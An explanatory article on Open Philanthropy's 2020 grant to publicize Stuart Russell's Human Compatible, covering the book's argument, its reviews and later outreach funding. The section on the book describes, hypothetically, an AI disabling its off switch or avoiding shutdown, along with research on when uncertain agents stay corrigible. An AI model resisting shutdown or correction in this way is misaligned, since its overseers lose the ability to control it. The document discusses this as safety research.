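# Open Philanthropy's grant to Press Shop to publicize Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

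## What the grant record says

In January 2020 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organization, recommended a grant of $17,000 to the publicity firm Press Shop to help publicize *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Stuart Russell, who wrote the book, is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), which researches AI safety. He argues in the book that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves, and he proposes a different way of building AI to prevent this. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced AI", the focus area from which it also funded CHAI. Daniel Dewey was the grant investigator, the staff member who examines the proposal.

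The public record of the grant is two short paragraphs, which appear almost word for word on two websites, and a line in a database. Any other information has to come from Open Philanthropy's accounts of how it works, its other grants to Russell's center, and Press Shop's description of its work.

### Who decided and who paid

The grant is described as "recommended" because the company that employed most of Open Philanthropy's staff generally did not pay out the grants they investigated. Instead, it sent formal recommendations to outside funding partners, which ran their own legal checks before approving anything. One of those partners was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The January 2020 award date comes from *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*, an entry in Good Ventures' own portfolio, so Good Ventures presumably paid the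 grant.

In practice, Open Philanthropy's recommendation settled whether a grant was made. Its partners made over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 grants it had formally recommended by about 2023, and most of the exceptions were cancellations that the grantees had asked for. Good Ventures had no employees of its own, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research. Tuna and Moskovitz sat on the board of the company that employed the grant investigators, and ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a compilation of tax filings, also lists them among the foundation's officers. If anyone wrote down a full case for spending $17,000 on book publicity, it is probably in Open Philanthropy's files.

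Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On November 18, 2025, it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) linked the new name to a plan to advise more donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz, and said its mission had not changed. Good Ventures is still one of the entities that award its grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

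### The stated reasons

On the grant page, Open Philanthropy said the money was for "expenses related to publicizing" the book, which it described as a work that "examines and proposes solutions to risks posed by advanced artificial intelligence". It identified Russell by his post at CHAI and noted that the grant follows support to CHAI in August 2016 and November 2019 and falls within the focus area on AI risk.

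This implies two reasons for the grant. The book was about a problem that Open Philanthropy worked on, and Open Philanthropy already backed its author. Neither reason explains why publicity for a book was a good use of the money. The page contains no budget, no forecast, no target for coverage or sales, and no criteria for judging whether the grant succeeded. Open Philanthropy also did not explain which readers it hoped to reach or why the publisher's own publicity was not enough.

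The page for CHAI's launch grant is very different. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* argues that an academic center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, let those already in the field spend more time on it, and help establish the subject within machine learning. It lists Russell's other sources of money and gives his estimate that the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later. Unlike the Press Shop page, it also includes a forecast that can be scored: a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisors would think its reputation reasonably good.

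The 2016 page also contains the closest thing to a published argument for promoting Russell to the public. Open Philanthropy wrote that he appeared more focused on reducing these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and called him "an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field". That opinion may well have motivated the publicity grant, since a funder that thinks someone communicates well has a reason to help him reach an audience. But Open Philanthropy published it more than three years earlier, to justify funding a research center, and did not repeat it on the Press Shop page.

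The shortness of the later page probably means little. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 over two years for graduate student and postdoc research at CHAI, again with Dewey as investigator, and the page for that grant is just as brief. So is the page for a $705,000 grant, about forty times the size of Press Shop's, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an organization that hired machine learning researchers to work with CHAI. Short pages were ordinary for this group of grants, so the length is no sign that anyone thought less hard about the book.

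The page's authorship is another reason not to rely on its exact wording. According to a note at the top, the page was "reviewed but not written" by Dewey, and Press Shop staff also reviewed it. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that the communications team normally drafts the text and the investigator approves it, sometimes after edits. The investigator may also send it to the grantee, who sometimes suggests corrections. The two paragraphs are therefore a communications team's summary that Dewey accepted, and are weak evidence of how he reasoned.

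A fuller private document may exist. Under the standard process, an investigator submits a write-up to senior staff explaining the case for a grant, and they discuss it before approving. But according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, certain senior program staff can recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool of money without the standard approval. That page describes current practice, and no public source indicates whether the $17,000 grant was made this way in 2020.

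### Three months after publication

The book came out on October 8, 2019. CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019) announced it the same day, with links to the US and UK editions. Good Ventures gives only the month of the award, so the gap between the award and the book's release was somewhere between 85 and 115 days.

That is late for a book launch. *News for Authors* says Penguin Random House authors meet their marketing and publicity team six to nine months before publication. For a book due in October 2019, that meeting would have fallen between January and April. By publication day, CHAI was already quoting reviews from *Nature*, *Kirkus Reviews* and *Library Journal*.

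The money could have paid for work Press Shop had done in the fall, extended a campaign already under way, or started a new one. It could also have gone toward promoting the paperback. A bookseller lists a Penguin paperback of *Human Compatible* with a date of July 2020, six months after the award, which would fit a publicist's usual lead time. The timing may be a coincidence, and Open Philanthropy did not mention a paperback.

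The evidence on whether the grant covered past or future spending is thin and mixed. Open Philanthropy's general description of its process has work on a project starting after the funds arrive, which suggests the spending was still to come. But "expenses" is a natural word for a bill already received. CHAI's October announcement directed media inquiries to a member of its own staff and did not mention Press Shop. That might mean the firm had not started yet, or only that the center preferred to handle inquiries itself.

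The date of the award also does little to show when Dewey began looking at the proposal. Open Philanthropy estimated that a typical investigation took one to three months, followed by one or two weeks for internal approval, but a small or urgent grant, or one to a familiar organization, could take a week or less to investigate. Dewey could have started before the book went on sale or after New Year.

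The grant's effect depends on when Press Shop did the work and who it expected to pay. If the firm worked only after January 2020, the grant cannot have produced the reviews and interviews of the previous fall. If the firm had already done the work, expecting someone else to pay, the coverage would have happened anyway and the grant mainly relieved whoever owed the bill. The grant could be credited with the fall coverage only if the firm had counted on the grant from the start.

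### The firm and its trade

Open Philanthropy identified the recipient only as "the publicity firm Press Shop". The best match is Press Shop PR, a book-publicity business that Leah Paulos, a former magazine editor, launched in 2012, according to Writerscast's *Publishing Talks Interview with Leah Paulos Press Shop PR* (2024). Leanpub, which interviewed Paulos the same year, places her in Brooklyn. Her firm often calls itself just "Press Shop", and many of its clients, like Russell, are academics writing for a general audience.

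The online.pr directory entry *The Press Shop* is a plausible source of confusion. It describes a San Francisco agency, across the bay from Berkeley, that was founded in 2016. But that agency specializes in crisis communications, such as handling scandals and regulatory trouble, so it is an unlikely choice to promote a book about AI.

The identification is very likely right, but it rests on the name and the line of business, without direct confirmation. Press Shop's *Testimonials* has 18 endorsements from authors, a literary agent and a publisher, but none from Russell. In Book Notions' *Q&A With Leah Paulos*, Paulos was asked to list authors she had represented and named the historian Timothy Snyder and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, among others, but not Russell. These omissions are weak evidence against the identification, because the firm had worked on campaigns for over 300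 authors by 2024 and any short list leaves out most of them.

A book publicist pitches a book to editors, producers and hosts, who decide whether to cover it, whereas an advertiser buys the space. Press Shop says it seeks reviews, interviews, profiles, excerpts and op-eds. The publicist first reads the book and finds a news hook, a reason for a journalist to care about it this week. The publicist then writes a pitch, sends it to journalists the firm knows, and follows the piece through to publication or broadcast. Paulos told Book Notions that authors should offer outlets a hook beyond the book's publication. That advice is especially relevant to a book that has been out for three months.

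Publishers have their own publicists, but Press Shop says they are "extremely stretched" because they juggle forthcoming, current and older titles, whereas an outside firm can take on a limited number of books each season. This is a sales pitch, but the difference in workload is believable. The two kinds of publicist can also work together. In one testimonial, Haley Cohen Gilliland describes the firm collaborating with her in-house publicist. In another, the novelist A. Igoni Barrett recalls his publisher, Graywolf Press, telling him that Press Shop would lead the campaign.

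The firm advertises coverage in *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker* and appearances on *The Daily Show*. The list shows that the firm can reach those outlets, but it leaves out the pitches that editors ignored, so readers can't use it to estimate the firm's chances of success with Russell's book.

Authors or publishers usually hire book publicists, and a philanthropic foundation is a less obvious source of money. Open Philanthropy did not publish Press Shop's fee, so the $17,000 grant may have covered all or only part of the campaign. The foundation also did not say whether Russell, CHAI or the publisher had hired the firm.

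### The size of the grant

The $17,000 grant was very small compared with the funder's other support for Russell's center. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* dates the $200,000 research grant to November 2019, two months before the Press Shop award. A later Open Philanthropy page that mentions its support for BERI dates the $705,000 grant to the same month. A large renewal followed a year after the publicity grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists it at an amount that the foundation updated in 2024.

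| Award date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | $17,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley, to launch CHAI (five years) | $5,555,550 | 0.3% |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley, for student and postdoc research at CHAI (two years) | $200,000 | 8.5% |
| November 2019 | BERI, for work with CHAI (two years) | $705,000 | 2.4% |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley, to renew CHAI's funding (five years) | $11,955,246 | 0.14% |

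The grant was also small compared with the foundation's other spending. Good Ventures disbursed $151.3 million for charitable purposes in the fiscal year that ended in June 2020, according to ProPublica, so the publicity grant was about one dollar in every 8,900. Open Philanthropy lists it in its grants database near three other awards for work on AI risk, and it is the smallest of the four. The next smallest, $30,751, went to the RAND Corporation for research on AI assurance methods.

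A grant of this size may get little follow-up. Investigators commonly ask grantees for an update every six months, but Coefficient Giving notes that some grants, especially smaller ones, involve no check-ins. The law typically requires funders to collect a brief narrative or financial report from for-profit grantees, though. If that rule applied to Press Shop in 2020, the firm probably sent a short account of how it spent the $17,000. Neither Open Philanthropy's page nor Good Ventures' entry includes one.

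## What the book argues and how the press received it

### The case against fixed objectives

In *Human Compatible*, Russell criticizes how his own field defines success. AI researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. A person supplies the objective, the machine pursues it, and a smarter machine pursues it more effectively. Russell calls this the standard model. Rohin Shah, a graduate student at CHAI who summarized the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, notes that fields outside AI use the model too, with statisticians minimizing expected loss and control theorists minimizing a cost function.

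People rarely manage to write down everything they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and his daughter. Russell's modern example is the software that picks social media posts to maximize clicks. It can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software pushes users toward extremes. That software isn't very intelligent, and he expects a more capable machine to do more damage with a badly chosen goal.

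Switching such a machine off may not work either. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell doubts that designers can simply forbid this, since a clever enough robot could obey the rule and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares such rules to tax law, where people have tried and failed for thousands of years to close the loopholes.

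He offers three principles to guide the people who design AI:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

"Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine learns these preferences without adopting them. A robot that watches someone drink coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee too.

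Russell models the relationship between a person and a robot as an "assistance game", in which the person knows what she wants and the robot tries to help without knowing. In one example, Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55 cents. She makes two items while Robbie the robot watches, and then Robbie makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. On her own, Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.10. But that would lead Robbie to make 90 more staples, worth $49.50. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, worth $50. So she makes one of each, giving up 10 cents on her own items to gain 50 cents on Robbie's. Her choice is a signal that Robbie can interpret by working out why she would make it.

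### Why an uncertain machine accepts the off switch

The off-switch example, on pages 196 to 199 of the book, uses the same two characters. Robbie is now Harriet's personal assistant and can book her an expensive hotel. It doesn't know how much she would like the hotel at that price, and it treats every value from −40 to +60 as equally likely. It has three options:

- Book the hotel now. This is worth +10 on average, the midpoint of the range.
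- Drop the plan, which is worth 0.
- Explain the plan, wait, and let Harriet decide. There is a 40% chance that she dislikes the hotel and switches Robbie off, for a value of 0. There is a 60% chance that she likes it and lets Robbie go ahead, and the value then averages 30. The total is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Waiting is better because Harriet knows something that Robbie doesn't. In general, if the plan's value is *u*, booking gets the average of *u*, while waiting gets the average after replacing every negative value with 0. That second average is never lower than what Robbie could get by booking or quitting, and it is higher than both whenever Robbie thinks *u* could be either positive or negative. If Robbie were already certain whether *u* was positive or negative, it would gain nothing by asking Harriet.

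The result also depends on the interruption being minor for Harriet and her judgment being good. Russell discusses both conditions without giving figures, but some can be calculated from the hotel example. Waiting is worth 8 more than booking immediately, so Robbie should book without asking if the interruption reduces the value to Harriet by more than 8. If she makes the wrong call with probability *p*, she turns down some good bookings and approves some bad ones, and waiting is worth 18(1 − *p*) − 8*p*. That is less than 10, the value of booking immediately, once she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. Russell accepts this consequence, writing that a self-driving car should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off in the middle of the freeway.

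A robot that is confident and wrong is more worrying. Suppose Robbie is sure that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, and the true figure is 12. As evidence accumulates, Robbie will become certain that the answer is 25. It then has a fixed, mistaken objective and no reason to ask permission. Two critics whom Shah summarizes made similar objections. Ryan Carey argued that a shutdown button is a last resort for when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the machine's beliefs being right. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine that has learned all it can will act on its best estimate, as a machine with a fixed objective would, and may disable its off switch for the same reasons.

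Russell answers that the machine should never completely rule out a preference that a person could logically have. With enough evidence, it then becomes certain only of the truth, and Harriet has no reason to switch it off. He admits that this is difficult in practice and that he knew of no working example. Shah mostly agreed, reasoning that a machine with correct beliefs would know that people don't like being killed. But he doubted that computers could handle so many possibilities. He also pointed out that Russell's game ends as soon as Harriet decides. If it continued, Robbie might do better to disable the switch, do nothing risky, and watch her until it understood why she had wanted to switch it off.

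Shah's larger disagreement was with Russell's expectation that powerful AI would require several conceptual breakthroughs. Shah thought learning alone might be enough. In that case, a system could acquire goals during training that its designers never chose, so a theory of the right objective would solve only part of the problem.

### Reviews and replies

Most newspaper critics liked the book. Ian Sample, in *The Guardian*, found it convincing and called it the year's most important book on AI. Matthew Hutson, in *The Wall Street Journal*, praised its depth and dry wit. James McConnachie, in *The Times*, thought the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy. He wrote that it was "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs", though also "fascinating and significant". The blurb in CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) quotes only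 those last three words.

CHAI's launch page similarly leaves out the criticism in the *Nature* review. It quotes the review's description of the book as "a major stride in AI studies", but the reviewer, David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, was not persuaded that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Russell imagines a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in that.

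Russell made his case in a *New York Times* essay in October 2019, which The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted in part. He wrote that machines have only the objectives people give them, and that the danger was not a robot becoming conscious and hating people, as in Hollywood films. One of his examples of the danger was a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero.

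Melanie Mitchell (2019), a computer scientist with her own new book on AI, answered Russell in the same newspaper with *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. She argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, in which problem-solving can't be separated from emotions, desires and social judgment. She concluded that a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives along with its other abilities, from living in human society, and that common sense would restrain it. She conceded that she could not prove this, and she thought such machines were many decades away, if not centuries. AI has since advanced much faster than that timescale suggests, which weakens her case for not worrying yet but doesn't settle whether a more capable machine would also have good sense.

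Russell had anticipated some of these objections in the book. In passages quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he asks what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He also argues that a threat being far off is a poor reason to wait, because nobody who spotted an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069 would put off the work until 2068. Russell adapted his chapter of replies into *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

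Russell's definition of intelligence partly answers Leslie and Mitchell. If intelligence means success at achieving an objective, a machine can be very intelligent and have a terrible objective. Mitchell would reply that this definition leaves out most of what intelligence is. She and Russell are closer on where a machine's values should come from, since Russell also wants machines to learn from people. He thinks designers have to make that happen, while she expects it to come with general intelligence. The two later debated on a Munk Debates podcast, according to Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*.

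In his *Slate Star Codex* review, Scott Alexander was more interested in how the book could help the cause of AI safety. He valued it as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought the subject was worth writing books about. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had played that role since 2014, but Bostrom was a philosopher and his book was openly strange. Russell had made the same risk sound normal, and Alexander could imagine his mother nodding along. This was probably the most encouraging praise the book got for anyone paying to publicize it.

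Alexander's complaint was that the chapter on present-day misuse of AI overstated the harm from deepfakes, algorithmic bias and automation. He cited studies finding that YouTube's recommendations did not radicalize viewers. He worried that people who fell for every panic about AI would lose credibility when they needed it, but he granted that a careful reader would notice Russell's qualifications. The book lists "the resurgence of fascism" among the consequences of click-maximizing software. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell wrote only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism.

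Some reviewers focused more on the book's closing thoughts on how people should live alongside capable machines. Mark Vernon, a psychotherapist writing in the *Church Times*, objected that Russell tells people to become "good at being human" without saying much about what that involves. John Gilbey, in *Times Higher Education*, was more sympathetic, writing that the solution was probably cultural rather than technical and needed public deliberation.

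### The coverage in order

CHAI ran its own publicity from the first day, with Caroline Jeanmaire as its press contact. On October 8 a CHAI employee helping with the launch, presumably Jeanmaire, posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. The employee asked readers to order the book early and review it honestly on Amazon and Goodreads, since even unfavorable reviews would improve its search ranking, and said the first few weeks seemed very important to a book's success. The same person announced Russell's Reddit question-and-answer session in December, according to EA Forum's *Stuart Russell*, an index of posts about him.

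Russell could discuss his ideas at greater length on podcasts than in newspapers. The Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, released an interview with him on publication day. According to Shah, Russell said in the interview that he was writing for three audiences. He wanted laypeople to understand AI, AI researchers to abandon the standard model, and academics in other fields to help work out how behavior reveals preferences. He also appeared on the Mindscape episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, on 80,000 Hours, and with the psychologist Steven Pinker on another Future of Life Institute episode.

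In early 2020, coverage came from smaller or more specialized outlets. The Bayesian Investor blog's review of *Human Compatible* said Russell had more relevant prestige than any earlier author on the subject. Kanta Dihal's review in Physics Today retells Russell's story of guessing, off the record, that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime, and of the *Daily Telegraph* publishing the remark less than two hours later with pictures of Terminator robots. The Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics organization in New York, interviewed him about autonomous weapons and AI governance. The technology blog TechTalks published a review, which The Next Web also ran, urging readers to reflect on his warnings.

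| Date | Coverage or event |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | *Financial Times* and McKinsey put the book on the longlist for their business book award |
| October 2 | Leslie's review in *Nature* |
| October 6 | McConnachie's review in *The Times* |
| October 8 | Publication, Future of Life Institute podcast, CHAI's appeal for reader reviews |
| October | Russell's *New York Times* essay; *Guardian* podcast |
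| October 18 | Richard Waters's review in the *Financial Times* |
| October 19 | Shah's summary on the EA Forum |
| October 24 | Sample's review in *The Guardian* |
| October 31 | Mitchell's reply in *The New York Times* |
| November 19 | Hutson's review in *The Wall Street Journal* |
| November 29 | Vernon's review in the *Church Times* |
| December 16 | Reddit session |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy's grant to Press Shop |
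| January 17 | Bayesian Investor review |
| January 30 | Slate Star Codex review |
| February 1 | Physics Today review |
| February 19 | Carnegie Council podcast |
| March 16 | TechTalks review of *Human Compatible* |

No known source credits Press Shop with any of this coverage. Reviewers and podcast hosts rarely mention the publicist who sent them a book, so the lack of credit is little evidence of whether Press Shop helped secure the coverage.

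The dates don't show that Press Shop's work led to any of the coverage. All the major newspaper reviews in the table appeared before the award, and the later items have other plausible explanations. Alexander had an obvious reason to notice the book, since its index lists his blog. Carnegie Council recorded its interview after Russell gave a conference talk. *Physics Today* probably commissioned its February review before Press Shop could have done much with a January grant. Later items can also result from much earlier publicity. *Human compatible book review* (2021) was posted about 16 months after its writer first came across Russell in the *Guardian* podcast. Crediting the firm with a particular item would require evidence such as a pitch email, a campaign report or an editor's recollection.

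### Later editions and later research

The American paperback of *Human Compatible* came out on November 17, 2020, so the July paperback was probably the British one. That year, Russell defended the book before three critics at the American Political Science Association's annual meeting.

In 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series by a prominent thinker. Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain on September 28, 2023, with a new cover that advertised the lectures. The reissue keeps the original chapters and adds an afterword of about 26 pages on developments since 2019. Penguin evidently still saw a market for the book, though the reissue does not show how many copies had sold.

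Russell repeated the book's central argument in a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, proposing that uncertainty about the true objective would make machines more controllable and deferential. But research from his own center has narrowed the off-switch result. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, studied a version of the game in which the AI knows things that the person doesn't. They found that the AI's best strategy can include avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. In the hotel example, Harriet's refusal was informative because she knew what the hotel was worth to her. If Robbie has facts that she lacks, her refusal may only reflect her ignorance of them.

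*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also extends the game, replacing the single robot with two agents that are unsure which of two kinds of game they are playing. It works out the conditions under which they would remain corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them or shut them down.

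## How the grant compares with Open Philanthropy's other outreach funding

### The 2016 warning about publicity

In 2016, less than four years before it recommended the grant to Press Shop, Open Philanthropy was wary of drawing attention to AI risk. Its leader, Holden Karnofsky, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority that year, but warned that it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good".

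One of his worries was that if a funder raised the profile of AI risk, journalists might exaggerate it or get it wrong, which he thought had already happened to some degree. Bad coverage could lead governments to regulate too early. He believed regulation at the time would probably slow useful systems that posed little danger, or drive research underground or abroad. AI researchers who opposed such rules might also become hostile to any talk of risk, and Open Philanthropy needed their help.

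He planned to fund existing organizations, technical research, policy analysis, and fellowships to train more people to work on the problem, and he left room for other opportunities. His plans did not include publicity. The closest he came to outreach was an interest in institutions that could publish credible analysis of whether governments should regulate AI, even if they concluded that governments should not do so for the foreseeable future.

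Karnofsky also wanted top AI researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks. His team had asked for 35 conversations with researchers it didn't already know well, and had held 25. It met fewer strong skeptics than expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been skeptical declined to talk.

No known document applies this warning to *Human Compatible*, so whether the grant was consistent with it is a matter of inference. Russell was clearly the kind of researcher Karnofsky had hoped would lead. A book also has room for qualifications that a news story leaves out. Karnofsky wanted to interest people in reducing the risks without making them see AI as more threatening than positive, and a book that proposes a safer way to build AI seems better suited to that than a warning alone.

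The grant paid for publicity, which Karnofsky had warned about. Editors may pick the most frightening angle, as the *Daily Telegraph* did with its Terminator pictures. Open Philanthropy may have thought that a careful author made this risk acceptable, or it may have become less worried about publicity since 2016. It was also willing to promote other books.

### Money to promote four books

In January 2020, the same month as the Press Shop award, Open Philanthropy funded the promotion of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival. The date comes from Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Support for The Precipice*. The grant went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. According to Open Philanthropy, the Centre hoped the book would inform people about longtermism,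 the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

Open Philanthropy also paid Brian Christian to promote his book *The Alignment Problem* and funded a publicity assistant for Richard Fisher's *The Long View*.

| Book | Recipient | Award date | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* | Press Shop | January 2020 | $17,000 | Support the expenses of publicizing the book |
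| *The Precipice* | Centre for Effective Altruism | January 2020 | $38,350 (two grants) | Inform people inside and outside effective altruism about longtermism |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Brian Christian | Unconfirmed | $60,859 | Interest "academics and others" in AI alignment |
| *The Long View* | Alexandra Balwit | Before publication, exact date unconfirmed | $45,000 | Support Balwit's work as publicity assistant |

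The four awards total $161,209, and about a tenth of that went to publicizing Russell's book. The awards paid for different things, so the small share doesn't necessarily mean Open Philanthropy thought less of his book. The $45,000 for an assistant, for example, looks more like several months' pay than a publicist's fee.

Daniel Dewey investigated the Press Shop grant, Claire Zabel investigated the grants for *The Precipice*, and Nick Beckstead investigated the contract with Christian, so interest in book promotion was not limited to one employee. The timing of the Press Shop grant was more unusual, because it came three months after *Human Compatible* was published. Ord's book came out in 2020, so his award came before publication or at most a few weeks after it.

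The page for *The Alignment Problem* is probably the best guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted from publicity for *Human Compatible*. Both books are about getting AI systems to do what people want, and Open Philanthropy made both awards as part of its work on AI risk. If the team had the same hope for Russell's book, it cared at least as much about reaching academics who might take up the subject as about reaching the general public. This is a guess, because a different person investigated each award and "others" could mean anyone.

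### Free copies and essay contests

Open Philanthropy also paid to give people books directly. It recommended up to $24,000 for copies of *The Precipice* for people attending a conference on existential risk at Stanford, and a further $240,000 for the Eon Essay Contest, in which students wrote about the same book. The contest money covered prizes, copies for contestants and people to review the essays. Open Philanthropy recommended $80,500 for a similar contest about *What We Owe the Future*, philosopher William MacAskill's case for longtermism.

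Together these awards came to as much as $344,500, more than twice the total for promoting the four books. Contests are better at getting people to engage with an argument, because entrants have to write about the book, while someone who sees a newspaper review may never open the book. But a review can reach far more people, including many who would never enter a contest about human extinction.

Including the copies and the contest, Open Philanthropy spent up to $302,350 to get people to read *The Precipice*, nearly 18 times what it spent publicizing *Human Compatible*. There are no known comparable grants for free copies of Russell's book or contests about it.

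### A growing budget for outreach

Dewey also investigated a larger outreach grant the same year. Longterm Wiki, a website that reproduces the funder's grant descriptions, lists a $176,000 grant to the Future of Life Institute in November 2020 for producing educational materials on AI risk.

In July 2021 Open Philanthropy published an open call for outreach proposals, written by Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who worked on the program. *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (2021) lists podcasts, YouTube channels, online courses, magazines and books, including fiction. It also lists "strategic promotion of existing content", which describes the Press Shop grant well, though the call came 18 months after that grant.

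Bergal and Zabel based their argument partly on a survey of about 200 people whom advisers had picked out as having the potential to do good longtermist work. Most had recently made career changes that the funder approved of. The writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer each ranked among the ten biggest influences on respondents' careers. On one measure, Bostrom's work had 68% of the impact of the most influential organization. Bergal and Zabel concluded that spreading works with a strong track record might achieve more for the same effort than creating new ones.

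This is the fullest published argument for grants like the one to Press Shop, but the survey covered people who had already become involved, so it can't show how many others read the same books without getting involved. It is also better evidence about books that have already changed people's careers than about a new one like Russell's.

Bergal and Zabel also worried about careless content, but while Karnofsky feared bad regulation and hostile researchers, they feared that a poor presentation would put off potentially sympathetic people. That concern makes sense for a program meant to recruit talented people. They were open to projects that would need millions of dollars a year, and when a reader asked about the total budget, Bergal replied that there was "no set maximum".

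After about a year, the program had received 93 applications and given out more than $5 million. Roughly 70 were relevant, and 25 of those had received funding, at an average of more than $200,000 each. The 25 included the Eon contest and *Asterisk*, a new quarterly magazine. In other grants to build the same community, Open Philanthropy recommended $234,000 to launch an online magazine about humanity's long-term interests and $47,500 to support Richard Chappell's public writing and book projects on utilitarianism and effective altruism.

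The larger sums went to video and advertising. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre* lists three grants to Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science videos, and a much smaller one for a center that helps journalists find AI safety experts. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* records a grant to advertise a career-advice organization.

| Award date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Multiple of the Press Shop grant |
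|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Future of Life Institute, educational materials on AI risk | $176,000 | 10 |
| December 2021 | Kurzgesagt, video creation and translation | $2.6 million | 153 |
| March 2022 | Kurzgesagt, short videos | $3 million | 176 |
| May 2023 | Kurzgesagt, video production | $1.7 million | 100 |
| August 2023 | AI Safety Communications Centre | $288,000 | 17 |
| February 2025 | 80,000 Hours, marketing and advertising | $2.7 million | 159 |

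The Kurzgesagt grants show how much Open Philanthropy would spend to reach a mass audience, but not how much it spent on outreach about AI, because they were not specifically for videos about AI. The communications center's work was closer to Press Shop's, but it supported the AI safety community as a whole, while Press Shop promoted one author.

Coefficient Giving has since replaced the 2021 call with two programs. *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk* covers courses, fellowships and conferences. Media projects fall under *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which invites applications for books, documentaries, podcasts and websites that offer "thoughtful evidence-based discussion" of the subject.

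The examples in that call would probably have reassured Karnofsky in 2016. One is a documentary series on whether AI systems might scheme against people, with good arguments on both sides. Another is a book on how powerful AI might change society that doesn't focus only on bad scenarios. The new call no longer lists promoting existing work as a separate category, but it is open to projects that bring familiar subjects to new audiences, so a book campaign might still qualify.

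Coefficient Giving also funds journalism. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists it first among the center's funders but gives no amount. The center's fellowship pays for nine-month placements in newsrooms, which have included *The Guardian*, Bloomberg and NBC News, according to *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*. The announcement says journalists can lead the public debate on AI and hold the big AI companies to account.

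### The complaint about rich donors

As this spending grew, critics began to argue that a few wealthy people were paying to make the public afraid of AI. In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had traced hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk to a small circle of donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. She estimated that the donors had given more than $1 billion in all and named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest.

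Weiss-Blatt's work is the best-documented part of the complaint, and Good Ventures' records support her basic point that much of the money comes from a few people. But her $1 billion covers all efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research, not just publicity. The outreach awards described above and everything from the first year of the 2021 call, including the Kurzgesagt videos, come to about $16 million, less than 2% of her total. The true share is higher because the list is incomplete and scientists on research grants also talk to reporters, but most of the money evidently went to other things.

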